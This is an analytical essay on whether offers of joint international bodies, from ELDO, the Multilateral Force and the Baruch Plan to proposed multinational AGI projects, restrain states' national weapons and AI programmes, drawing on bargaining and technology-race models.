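# Whether offers of joint international bodies restrain national AI and weapons programmes

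## What is being offered, and how restraint would be recognised

Governments that want to keep another state from building its own weapon, rocket or powerful technology have often offered it a share in a joint one. In 1966 the United States backed the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO), in which six European countries and Australia were building a satellite rocket. In a telegram to American embassies that April, State Department officials gave as part of their reasoning that joint rocket work absorbed engineers and money that might otherwise go to national programmes, which leaned towards missiles. The president's adviser Rostow (1966) passed on the final approval in July in *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*. The approval was on condition that no member use American help to improve its nuclear missiles.

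Offers of joint international bodies range from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy to current proposals for multinational AI projects. It is hard to tell whether they restrain national programmes, because a state that accepts one may never have meant to build much on its own.

A *joint body* is an organisation that several states would own, staff or govern together, even if it is never created. A *national programme* is a state's effort to build a weapon, a launcher or advanced AI under its sole control, and the *target state* is the one whose national programme the offer is meant to discourage. *Restraint* means that the target state did not start its programme, or that it delayed, shrank or ended it, compared with what it would have done without the offer. Nobody can observe what the state would have done without the offer, so every claim of restraint rests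 on an inference.

### Four kinds of joint body

- A *joint force* holds and operates weapons or troops. The Multilateral Force (MLF), which Washington proposed to its NATO allies in the 1960s, would have put Polaris nuclear missiles on 25 surface ships at a cost of about $500 million a year, according to Time's *Multibafflement*.
- A *joint development body* builds a technology for its members, as ELDO did with rockets.
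- A *supply consortium* provides a product or service so that members need not make it themselves. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on one example, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites.
- An *oversight body* inspects, tests or sets rules but builds nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not move civil nuclear material into weapons, is the best known.

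Many proposals combine several measures. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a body that would build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people) for its members. It would sell cheap but restricted access to other countries, and its members would ban all other frontier training. If a state held back its own programme after such an offer, the cause might be the shared project, the cheap access or the ban.

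Some of the restraint also comes from conditions that sponsors attach to their offers. The terms Rostow circulated in 1966 kept ELDO's members from using American rocket technology for communications satellites outside Intelsat's single global system, apart from an American defence network. American export controls thus supported Intelsat, along with the appeal of its service.

### The technologies at issue

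A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, now usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, and enriching to 5 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel, which is called *reprocessing*.

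A state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant for civil use has some *latency*, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one. Diplomats therefore often offer fuel, since a state that can rely on buying it has a weaker civil case for owning the plant.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate on disarmament. It does not forbid uranium enrichment. CVCE, a research archive on European integration, records critics' complaints that the treaty balanced the two great powers' interests without laying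 the foundations for real disarmament. The IAEA is older than the treaty and separate from it. Its inspectors can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but they cannot shut a plant.

Computing power is the nearest thing to enriched uranium for *frontier AI*, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more computing power has generally yielded more capable models. Uppsala University (2026) lists energy, talent and data as the other key ingredients. Computing power is easier to count than talent, because few firms make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

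Computing power is also very unevenly spread. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint (2025) puts China's share at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, a sum that no coalition of middle powers could approach. The parallel with uranium fails in one respect, because a trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it does not need the computing power used to train it.

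### Three uses in bargaining

The simplest way to use a joint body is to offer it now as a substitute for a national programme. The target state gives up its own programme, or never begins one, and takes a place in the common one. George Ball, the American Under Secretary of State, made such an offer when he told a NATO group in Paris that Washington would seriously consider a "genuinely multilateral" missile force if the allies wanted one, as Time reported. Sponsors of a substitute tend to give away as little as they can. State Department historians describe the Multilateral Force (MLF) as a way to give the West Germans a reasonable part in managing NATO's nuclear weapons while Washington kept control of the strategic ones. The target state faces a commitment problem, because it has to trust that its place will still be there once it has nothing left to trade.

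A *reserve offer* is a joint body that the sponsor does not create but keeps available, so that the target state has a reason to wait. American officials treated the MLF as one during the NPT talks. According to a review of their consultations with Bonn, now in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified papers, they stood by the West Germans on "maintaining the MLF option" under the treaty. In 1965 they also discouraged Britain from tabling a draft that would have outlawed the force. A reserve offer avoids disputes over crews and budgets, but keeping the MLF available made the treaty harder to conclude because Soviet negotiators objected to the force.

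States can also form a coalition and threaten to go ahead without the target state. The threat is meant to worsen the target's outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses the joint body and carries on alone. In *Ruling the world*, Gruber (2000) attributes the rise of supranational institutions to this kind of power: once some states can go ahead together, others may join because staying out has become worse than before. Forethought applies the idea to AI, with the United States as the target. A small group of democracies would agree among themselves before negotiating with the United States, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought concedes that many of these demands are far outside what is likely today, and expects that to change only if governments come to believe that AGI is close.

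Some proposed coalitions do not aim at restraint. Uppsala University and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have both proposed that mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, pool resources to train competitive models so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese ones. If this succeeded, there would be one more frontier programme, unless the coalition then gave up its programme in exchange for limits on the others.

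### How an offer could restrain

An offer may meet the need behind the programme. In *The Special Committee*, Hughes (1966), then head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, found two motives for West Germany's interest in a joint nuclear force: security, because any war would be fought across German territory, and status, because Bonn had no nuclear role while Washington, London and Paris did. Above all, the Germans wanted a voice in how the United States would use its weapons in their defence. Hughes concluded that a permanent NATO committee for nuclear consultation, which would own no weapons, "may well suffice". That committee comes closest to an oversight body. If he was right, a sponsor who understands the need can meet it with a much smaller concession than sharing a missile fleet.

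A joint body may also absorb money and staff. Goodby (1966), in *Memorandum for the Record*, reports a White House space meeting at which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that many countries felt they had to make technical progress through military projects, and that turning to space would do everyone good. When the vice president asked whether this was "positive disarmament", McNamara agreed that it was. The choice of technology also mattered. State Department officials hoped to steer the Europeans towards liquid fuels that cannot sit in a rocket for long. Those fuels suit a planned satellite launch, but a missile has to stand ready for months, so it needs solid or storable fuel.

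There is some evidence that joint and national programmes competed for funds. Dutch sources told American diplomats that the French military would welcome ELDO's collapse, because France could then spend its contribution on national programmes, mostly military ones. This is hearsay, but it indicates the sign of restraint to look for, which is a joint body drawing money away from national programmes. The danger is that engineers take what they learn in the joint body back to their national programmes, which would explain why Washington attached conditions to its help.

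Membership may let partners veto the work, or at least see it from inside. Forethought proposes giving every founding government access to a kill switch in the project's data centres. It would also split the encrypted model among the founders, so that two thirds of them had to agree before anyone could run it. These measures would bind only the joint project, not any separate programme a state keeps at home.

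An offer may remove a government's justification for a national programme. A government that says it needs enrichment for electricity, or rockets for weather satellites, will find that claim harder to defend once someone offers it the fuel or the launches. Even a refusal has some use, because it gives other states grounds to suspect a military purpose and perhaps to act on that suspicion.

Finally, an offer may gain time, during which the target state's motive for its programme can fade. Hughes noticed that West German pressure for a share in actual weapons had weakened since the spring of 1965, partly because war in Europe seemed less likely. But the target state can equally gain time by continuing its programme under cover of the talks.

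### Four tests

Four tests apply to every case:

1. The target state had a national programme, or plans for one, before the offer.
2. The programme changed after the offer, in its budget, staff, schedule or aims.
3. Records of the target state's own decisions cite the offer as a reason.
4. The programme revived when the offer lapsed.

West Germany and the MLF show how much the first of these can matter. Ball (1965), in *The Danger from a Psychotic Germany*, warned that a West Germany without a joint force might turn to a national nuclear programme, a bargain with France or some "political adventure". But that same month an American embassy official in Bonn reported, in the memorandum published as the Wilson Center's *German Attitudes on Nuclear Defense Questions* (1965), that no responsible political leader, private group or body of opinion in the country thought an independent nuclear force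 desirable. Hughes agreed a year later. On this evidence, there was no programme for the MLF to stop, even if the fear in Washington was real. The witnesses are all American, and German planning papers could still change this conclusion.

Timing alone does little to prove that an offer caused restraint, and sometimes the restraint came first. Time recalled that Britain proposed ELDO to find a use for its Blue Streak missile after cancelling it as a weapon, so the joint body cannot have caused the cancellation.

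The third test requires the target state's records because a sponsor's papers show only what the sponsor hoped for. As evidence, diplomatic conversations fall between the two. In a talk with Secretary of State Dean Rusk, the record of which is in the National Security Archive, the German ambassador agreed that the alliance should not have more national nuclear forces and added that this was why joint ownership was significant. But he was arguing for something his government wanted, so a cabinet paper in which ministers gave up a plan because of the MLF would be much stronger evidence.

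By September 1966 the MLF was no longer under active discussion, and Hughes saw no German move towards a national force. The fourth test therefore counts against the idea that the offer had restrained Germany, but not conclusively, because the consultation committee had started work in the meantime and may have taken the MLF's place. A programme can also fail to revive for unrelated reasons, such as its team having dispersed.

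### Rival explanations

Four causes other than the offer of a joint body can lead a state to restrain its programme. One is coercion, which includes threats, sanctions and export controls. Another is a security guarantee, an ally's promise to defend the state. The programme may also have cost too much, or it may have been failing technically, in which case a joint body lets the government end it without embarrassment.

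Three of these applied in Western Europe in the 1960s. Hughes expected that if West Germany broke its formal undertaking not to make nuclear weapons, its European allies, the United States and the Soviet Union would all react strongly. American nuclear weapons already protected West Germany, although Europeans doubted that a president would risk American cities to defend them. The smaller allies did not want status enough to pay for a national force. Cost also threatens joint bodies. In June 1966, British ministers were ready to leave ELDO because of its budget.

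Guarantees are the hardest of the four to separate from the offer, because a joint body can itself be a guarantee. The MLF appealed to Bonn partly because it would have tied the United States more closely to West Germany. Governments also rarely rely on one instrument at a time. An American planning paper in the National Security Archive lists a position on the MLF alongside curbs on the spread of technical capabilities, a campaign at the UN General Assembly, a non-proliferation treaty, limits on delivery vehicles and a comprehensive test ban. The most useful cases are therefore those where the offer was made or withdrawn while the threats and guarantees around it stayed the same.

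## What bargaining theory predicts

A government that has been offered a place in a joint body must weigh it against its outside option. The choice can be written as an inequality. The target state accepts if

$$qS - k > pV - c - t$$

On the left, $S$ is the value to the target state of its share in the joint body's benefits, and $k$ is the contribution the state has to make. The offer's *credibility*, $q$, is the probability that the sponsor creates the body and that the body honours its terms. The right-hand side is the outside option, where $p$ is the probability that the national programme succeeds, $V$ is the value of success, $c$ is the programme's cost and $t$ is the penalties, such as sanctions, that other states would impose.

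Suppose, using invented numbers, that a national programme would be worth 100 if it succeeded, has a 0.6 chance of success and costs 30. Going alone then yields 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30. The sponsor offers a share worth 50 for a contribution of 5. At a credibility of 0.5, the offer yields 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20 and the state refuses. At 0.8, it yields 35 and the state accepts. The break-even point is 0.7, so a sponsor may be able to win acceptance without increasing the share if it makes the offer more credible, for instance by getting its legislature to approve the money.

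If credibility stays at 0.5 but other states threaten a penalty of 15, the value of going alone falls to 15, and the state does better to accept the weak offer, which is still worth 20. It would have refused this offer if it had faced no penalty, and the penalty alone would not have stopped it from building, since 15 is better than nothing. A historian who credited either measure alone with the result would be wrong.

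A state's acceptance of the offer doesn't prove that the offer restrained it either. If the national programme's chance of success were 0.3, the programme would be worth nothing even without the offer, and the state could join the joint body without giving anything up.

### Buying out a weapons programme

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a similar choice as an infinitely repeated game. A rising state can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would reduce a declining state's power. The rising state does not build if the declining state can credibly threaten preventive war or if the weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts them.

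Both states gain from trading concessions for a promise not to build weapons, because they avoid wasting money on them and can divide what they save. The declining state keeps making concessions because the rising state would start building if it stopped. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* points out that the rising state does better in every period by taking the concessions and avoiding the costs of a programme. The article counts Libya, South Korea and Australia among the successes of such agreements.

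Spaniel's middle range is also where an offer of a joint body could matter most. A state that can't afford a programme needs no inducement. But the state making the offer has to know which kind of state it faces. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a summary of a talk by Spaniel, if it is unsure of its rival's ability to build, or of what the rival has already done, it may find that its best offer still leaves some chance of a weapons programme. The likely reason is that an offer generous enough for the most capable state would give all the others more than they need. The summary also reports the less obvious result that making weapons more expensive often benefits both sides, including the state that might have built them.

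Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, are less confident that the parties will settle at once. In their theory, deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, and the punishment for breaking it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions.

The inequality shows why offers and threats grow together. Suppose the state in the example has already spent 25 of its 30, and its chance of success has risen to 0.9. Finishing now yields 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. At a credibility of 0.8, the sponsor would have to offer a share worth more than 112.5, which exceeds the value of the weapon. If the sponsor also threatens a penalty of 30, a share worth just over 75 is enough, but at the outset just under 44 would have been enough.

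In a related model by Bas and Coe, the rival observes the programme imperfectly and waits until success seems imminent before it attacks. That may help to explain the gap in the middle, since an attack is not yet a credible threat when the programme is half finished. Much then depends on chance, because the rival may discover progress too late or fight a preventive war over a programme that was less advanced than it thought.

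Bas and Coe conclude that the parties can make a deal only if costly conflict would occur without one, and they report that the historical record supports their predictions. If they are right, no successful offer to a rival can show the effect of an offer alone, because a threat of conflict always accompanied it. The theory fits offers to allies less well. Nobody expected the United States to attack West Germany over the MLF, so that offer, whatever its effect, was not the kind of bargain the theory describes.

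### When an offer encourages what it was meant to prevent

A sponsor usually offers most to the states that worry it most, and other governments can see this. In the earlier example, the joint body yields 35 for a state at a credibility of 0.8. If that state could raise its offered share from 50 to 70 by starting a national programme at a cost of 5, its total would be 0.8 × 70 − 5 − 5 = 46. It would gain 11 by starting a programme it does not intend to finish, and starting would be profitable at any cost below 16.

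A penalty of more than 11 for starting a programme would remove the incentive to start one, provided that the eventual settlement did not offset the penalty. That condition is hard to meet, because a state that gives up a programme will normally want the sanctions lifted in return.

Bas and Coe find the same problem later in a programme. A state that expects a generous late deal refuses the early one and continues its programme until it gets the better terms. In Spaniel's model, the rising state has no such reason to hold out, because the declining state offers full value straight away. Which theory fits better depends partly on whether sponsors respond to what a state could build or only to what it has visibly begun. Governments with many other problems may well respond only to what is visible.

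States have used nuclear latency as leverage. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence estimate, which found that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had tried to obtain military help or defence commitments by raising the prospect of going nuclear. Japan used its latency to bargain for the return of Okinawa. Volpe adds Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia as further cases from the following four decades.

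A state that uses its nuclear programme as a bargaining chip has to threaten to build weapons if refused and promise to stop if satisfied. As the programme advances, the threat becomes more convincing but the promise becomes less so. Volpe therefore places the best bargaining position, the "Goldilocks zone", at the point where a state first becomes able to produce fissile material by enrichment or reprocessing. After that, additional capability brings diminishing returns, because the state has to do more to prove its good intentions and mature programmes are harder to reverse.

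It's not obvious how this fits with Bas and Coe's claim that deals come early or late. A first enrichment plant might count as the middle of a programme, or as nearly the end because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The theories at least share the prediction that the concessions needed for a deal change as the programme advances.

Volpe also gives a reason not to overstate the perverse incentive. Governments do not normally pay for expensive nuclear projects "simply to accumulate negotiating chips". Japan and North Korea developed plutonium production for different purposes, and each later used it to press the United States. An offer is therefore more likely to persuade a government to continue a programme it might have dropped than to make it start one.

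This kind of leverage does not seem to require secrecy. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a model in which a state can arm in secret with one in which inspectors can verify what it does. Inspections made peace more likely in most circumstances. They also found that any gains from extortion available under ambiguity were also available under inspection. An oversight body may thus reduce the risk of war over a suspected programme without reducing the concessions the state can extract for stopping it.

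A sponsor could avoid rewarding states for starting a programme by giving the same benefits to every state that never starts one. The civil side of the NPT resembles this arrangement. But benefits available to everyone will be too small to dissuade the states that want weapons most. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded like members of a cartel to coerce those states, and that they could do so only because most other states complied voluntarily under a "grand bargain". Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted both alliances.

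Collusion raises $t$ in the inequality, because a state that defies one superpower can no longer expect shelter from the other. The joint benefits keep the number of holdouts low enough to police. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. Their theory does not easily explain cases in which a superpower had more urgent goals. The historian Hal Brands noted in an ISSF review forum that governments sometimes set non-proliferation aside for other goals, as happened with Pakistan.

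### Promises on both sides

So far $q$ has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on what each side will want to do after the deal, which is why the commitment problem matters.

The target state has to fear that the sponsor will cut its share later. Suppose it accepts, closes its laboratories and loses its engineers, so that its chance of national success falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Its outside option then falls in value from 30 to 10. At a credibility of 0.8, the sponsor could reduce the share from 50 to 19 and the state would still be better off staying. A state that foresees this will discount the original offer. This fear is reasonable. After the United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with Iran, the other signatories could not replace the sanctions relief Iran had bargained for, because the United States controlled most of it, according to Friends of Europe's *The Iran nuclear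 deal redux*. Iran went back to enriching uranium, to as much as 60 per cent.

The sponsor fears that the target state will take the benefits and build anyway, and this risk is especially high when the benefit is money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which a leader tries to persuade a laggard to drop out. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can keep the money and continue racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to race effectively. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

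Sharing technology can secure a bargain where payment fails. A laggard that regularly receives some of the leader's discoveries stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but that it depends on the gap between them. If even modest advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to deal. If modest advances are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind.

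The sponsor of a joint body and the target state have conflicting interests in its design. The sponsor wants the body to absorb the target state's engineers and money, because that makes a national programme harder. The target state needs to keep some of both, because its ability to leave is what makes the sponsor keep to the terms. Moscow found the 1946 American plan for atomic energy hard to accept partly for this reason, since the plan would have put Soviet work under international control while Washington still had its bombs.

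A similar trade-off appears in proposals to build treaty checks into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that verify what states do but leave them able to break out suddenly. It notes that such agreements look less stable at first, but a state that detects cheating can also restart at once, which reduces what the cheater can gain. This argument requires prompt detection. If one side could win decisively before the other noticed, leaving both able to break out would make matters worse.

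### Waiting on a reserve offer

A reserve offer asks less of the target state, which only has to wait. Suppose that the state expects 30 if it starts a national programme today and that a year's delay would reduce this to 28. There is a chance $h$ that the sponsor will create the joint body within the year, on terms worth 35. Waiting is better if

$$35h + 28(1 - h) > 30$$

which holds whenever $h$ is above about 0.29. The state does not have to think the body likely. Even odds are ample, and waiting keeps both possibilities open, whereas starting a programme might provoke the sponsor to withdraw the offer.

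Vagueness helps an offer restrain states at first. Until the sponsor says who will vote, pay or command, each government can imagine terms that suit it, and its 35 may be much higher than the final text would justify. But each year without a charter or a budget gives the state reason to lower $h$, and detailed talks may lower the 35 as well. Once either falls far enough, the state starts its programme. Even the MLF option that American officials kept open for Bonn could not have lasted indefinitely.

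An offer of a firm and lasting body may take longer to negotiate than a loose one, because the longer the terms will bind, the more each government stands to gain by holding out for better ones. If the target state continues its research during the talks, it loses almost nothing by delaying, and any positive $h$ is enough to keep it negotiating. To outsiders the state looks patient, although it has not restrained its programme.

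### Races for a dangerous technology

Deals to restrain weapons programmes are based on the assumption that the target state would benefit if its programme succeeded. Researchers who study races for advanced AI also consider the possibility that the technology itself causes a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to deploy such a technology. Each has a level of capability and decides how much to invest in safety. Safety slows it down: performance is capability minus safety, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner then deploys the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster worth 0. A successful winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is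 *enmity*, or how much it hurts to lose to this rival. State $i$ therefore expects

$$s_i \Pr(i \text{ wins}) + (1-\eta)\, s_j \Pr(j \text{ wins})$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two safety levels.

The model does not contain a joint body, but one could be represented by a smaller $\eta$, the loss from coming second, because members who share in the winner's benefits lose less. In the simplest version, where neither state knows its own capability, safety is inversely proportional to $\eta$ until it reaches its maximum, so halving $\eta$ would double investment in safety. Both states in this model always race, so a smaller $\eta$ makes them more cautious but does not end their programmes.

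The case for an oversight body is more mixed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the states see each other's capabilities, some pairs found they were far apart and competed less, while others found they were close and cut safety drastically to get ahead. On balance openness reduced risk, except in the races that governments fear most, the highly *decisive* ones in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

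*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more support to openness, because its players can respond to each other as they go. In its model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual pacing can be stable, and when it is high, racing no longer is. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model, reaches a bleaker result. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if its rivals did, but imperfect monitoring turns the situation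 into a war of attrition.

The players in both models are firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a firm in their model loses only its future profits in a disaster, and a government would presumably count other losses too.

Whether a joint body could help states stop altogether depends on what kind of game they are in. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. They vary the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the technology and the cost of losing control of it. Four situations result:

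- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause whatever the other does.
- In *Preemption*, fear of the other's lead outweighs fear of catastrophe, and both race. This is most common when they are nearly level.
- In *Trust*, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but neither wants to pause alone.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

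A joint body can help most in Trust, where the states already want the same thing but lack assurance. It is unnecessary in Safe Harmony. In Preemption, assurance is not enough, and the body would have to change the payoffs, perhaps by guaranteeing the loser a share. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. In Subversion, the body would need to offer an inducement to the laggard alone.

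They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move the world towards a pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The four situations are useful even to a reader who doubts the world is heading for the better ones.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) places the race for superintelligence in the Trust category. A state that expects a race to end in ruin gains little by cheating, so an agreement can work even if verification is far from perfect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that each country would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is over whether states prefer secret success to a mutual pause. If they do, they need policing, which someone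 has to fund.

In the main example of Gan's model, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't caught, while a country that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, the cheat gets only 1, as in an open race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. The time available for detection is limited by how long the laggard needs to catch up with a leader that has paused. This is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because computing power keeps growing while the visible gap in capability stays the same. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive as the pause continues.

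Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. With Gan's assumed costs, the most monitoring they will pay for can deter only cheating that takes at least 6.9 months. The laggard's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth, even though nobody has broken the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The agreement lasts for less time when the two countries are closer in computing power, and if they were equal, it could not begin at the original monitoring cost.

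Two of Gan's remedies resemble things a joint body could do. A common inspectorate might reduce the cost of monitoring. If both countries also committed themselves to the same safety research, as members of a joint laboratory might, a pause would become safer and more valuable, and in one illustration the agreement would last until month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and concedes that no evidence guides some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. The monitoring cost also excludes what a country would lose if inspectors learned its secrets.

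Fear of catastrophe makes an agreement to pause more attractive, but it can also make the agreement impossible to enforce. In a further calculation by Gan, an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough for the leader to join.

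### Who does the calculating

Most of these models, like the inequality, treat a state as a single actor with one set of payoffs, which hides disagreements within the state and changes of government. The French officers who would reportedly have welcomed ELDO's collapse valued a joint rocket differently from the ministers who had agreed to pay for it. A joint body can be worth more to a country than its national programme and still fail because the people who run the programme would lose by it. Even if a sponsor's government is sincere, the target state may give its offer low credibility because it expects an election to bring in a different government before the body delivers anything.

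These models also leave out how governments and private firms interact. Fudenberg and Koh model firms without governments, while Emery-Xu and colleagues model governments without firms. Gan treats each government as acting for its whole country, and he notes that his game does not solve for the choices of governments and domestic laboratories together. But in frontier AI, companies own much of what a government would have to put into a joint body, including the models, the data centres and the contracts of the people who build them. To offer a share in these assets, a government must first buy them or persuade or compel their owners, and the target state will consider how likely the government is to succeed when it judges whether the offer is real.

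## Offers between rivals: the Baruch Plan and shared missile defence

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to stop building its own bomb. The offer required each government to trust the other to keep its commitments, which was hard because they were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. By the end of the year the offer had failed.

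### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

American officials had considered simpler bargains first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes one that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, put to the cabinet in September 1945. The Soviets would refrain from atomic development, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Washington never made that offer. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal chaired its board of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

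The consultants did not believe that inspectors could control governments that owned dangerous plants. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and weapons-relevant plants, and do the research on explosives. Governments could still run power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly thought unusable in a bomb. Any nationally owned plant of a forbidden kind would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what its owner intended.

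The Authority would have spread its plants across several countries. If the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, none would be far ahead. The consultants in effect accepted that every side would have some latent capacity to build weapons, so that joining would be less risky.

The United States would have shared its knowledge in steps, which Acheson's committee set out in its covering letter to Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946):

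1. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had created the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science, but not the engineering know-how.
3. When it was ready to run factories, it would receive the industrial technology.
4. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it took over research on explosives.

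The Authority would likewise take control of raw materials first, then production plants and finally explosives. The letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs. It also estimated that, at the first step, a country with the industry, scientists and uranium to build a bomb in five years might save as much as one year by learning what the negotiators would have to be told.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch made the plan tougher. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. He also left more of the mining and refining to private firms and wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. The United States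 would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working effectively and the punishments were in place.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft, governments would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The Security Council veto would stay. He offered no system of inspection. At the end of July he told the Commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

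Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet officials would have had to reveal their uranium and their laboratories while American factories were still making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, raised this problem in a letter to Truman in July. He argued that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Inspectors might also pick out targets for an American attack. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

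Gromyko's draft was just as unattractive to Washington, which would have had to disarm within months, relying on a promise. American troops were going home from Europe, and officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm.

The veto got most of the public attention, although it probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much at home that he had little room to compromise on it.

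Inspection was a more serious obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their survival. This would have been a problem even if the negotiators had trusted each other more.

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that it looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The historian David Holloway describes the cables between Molotov and Stalin in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

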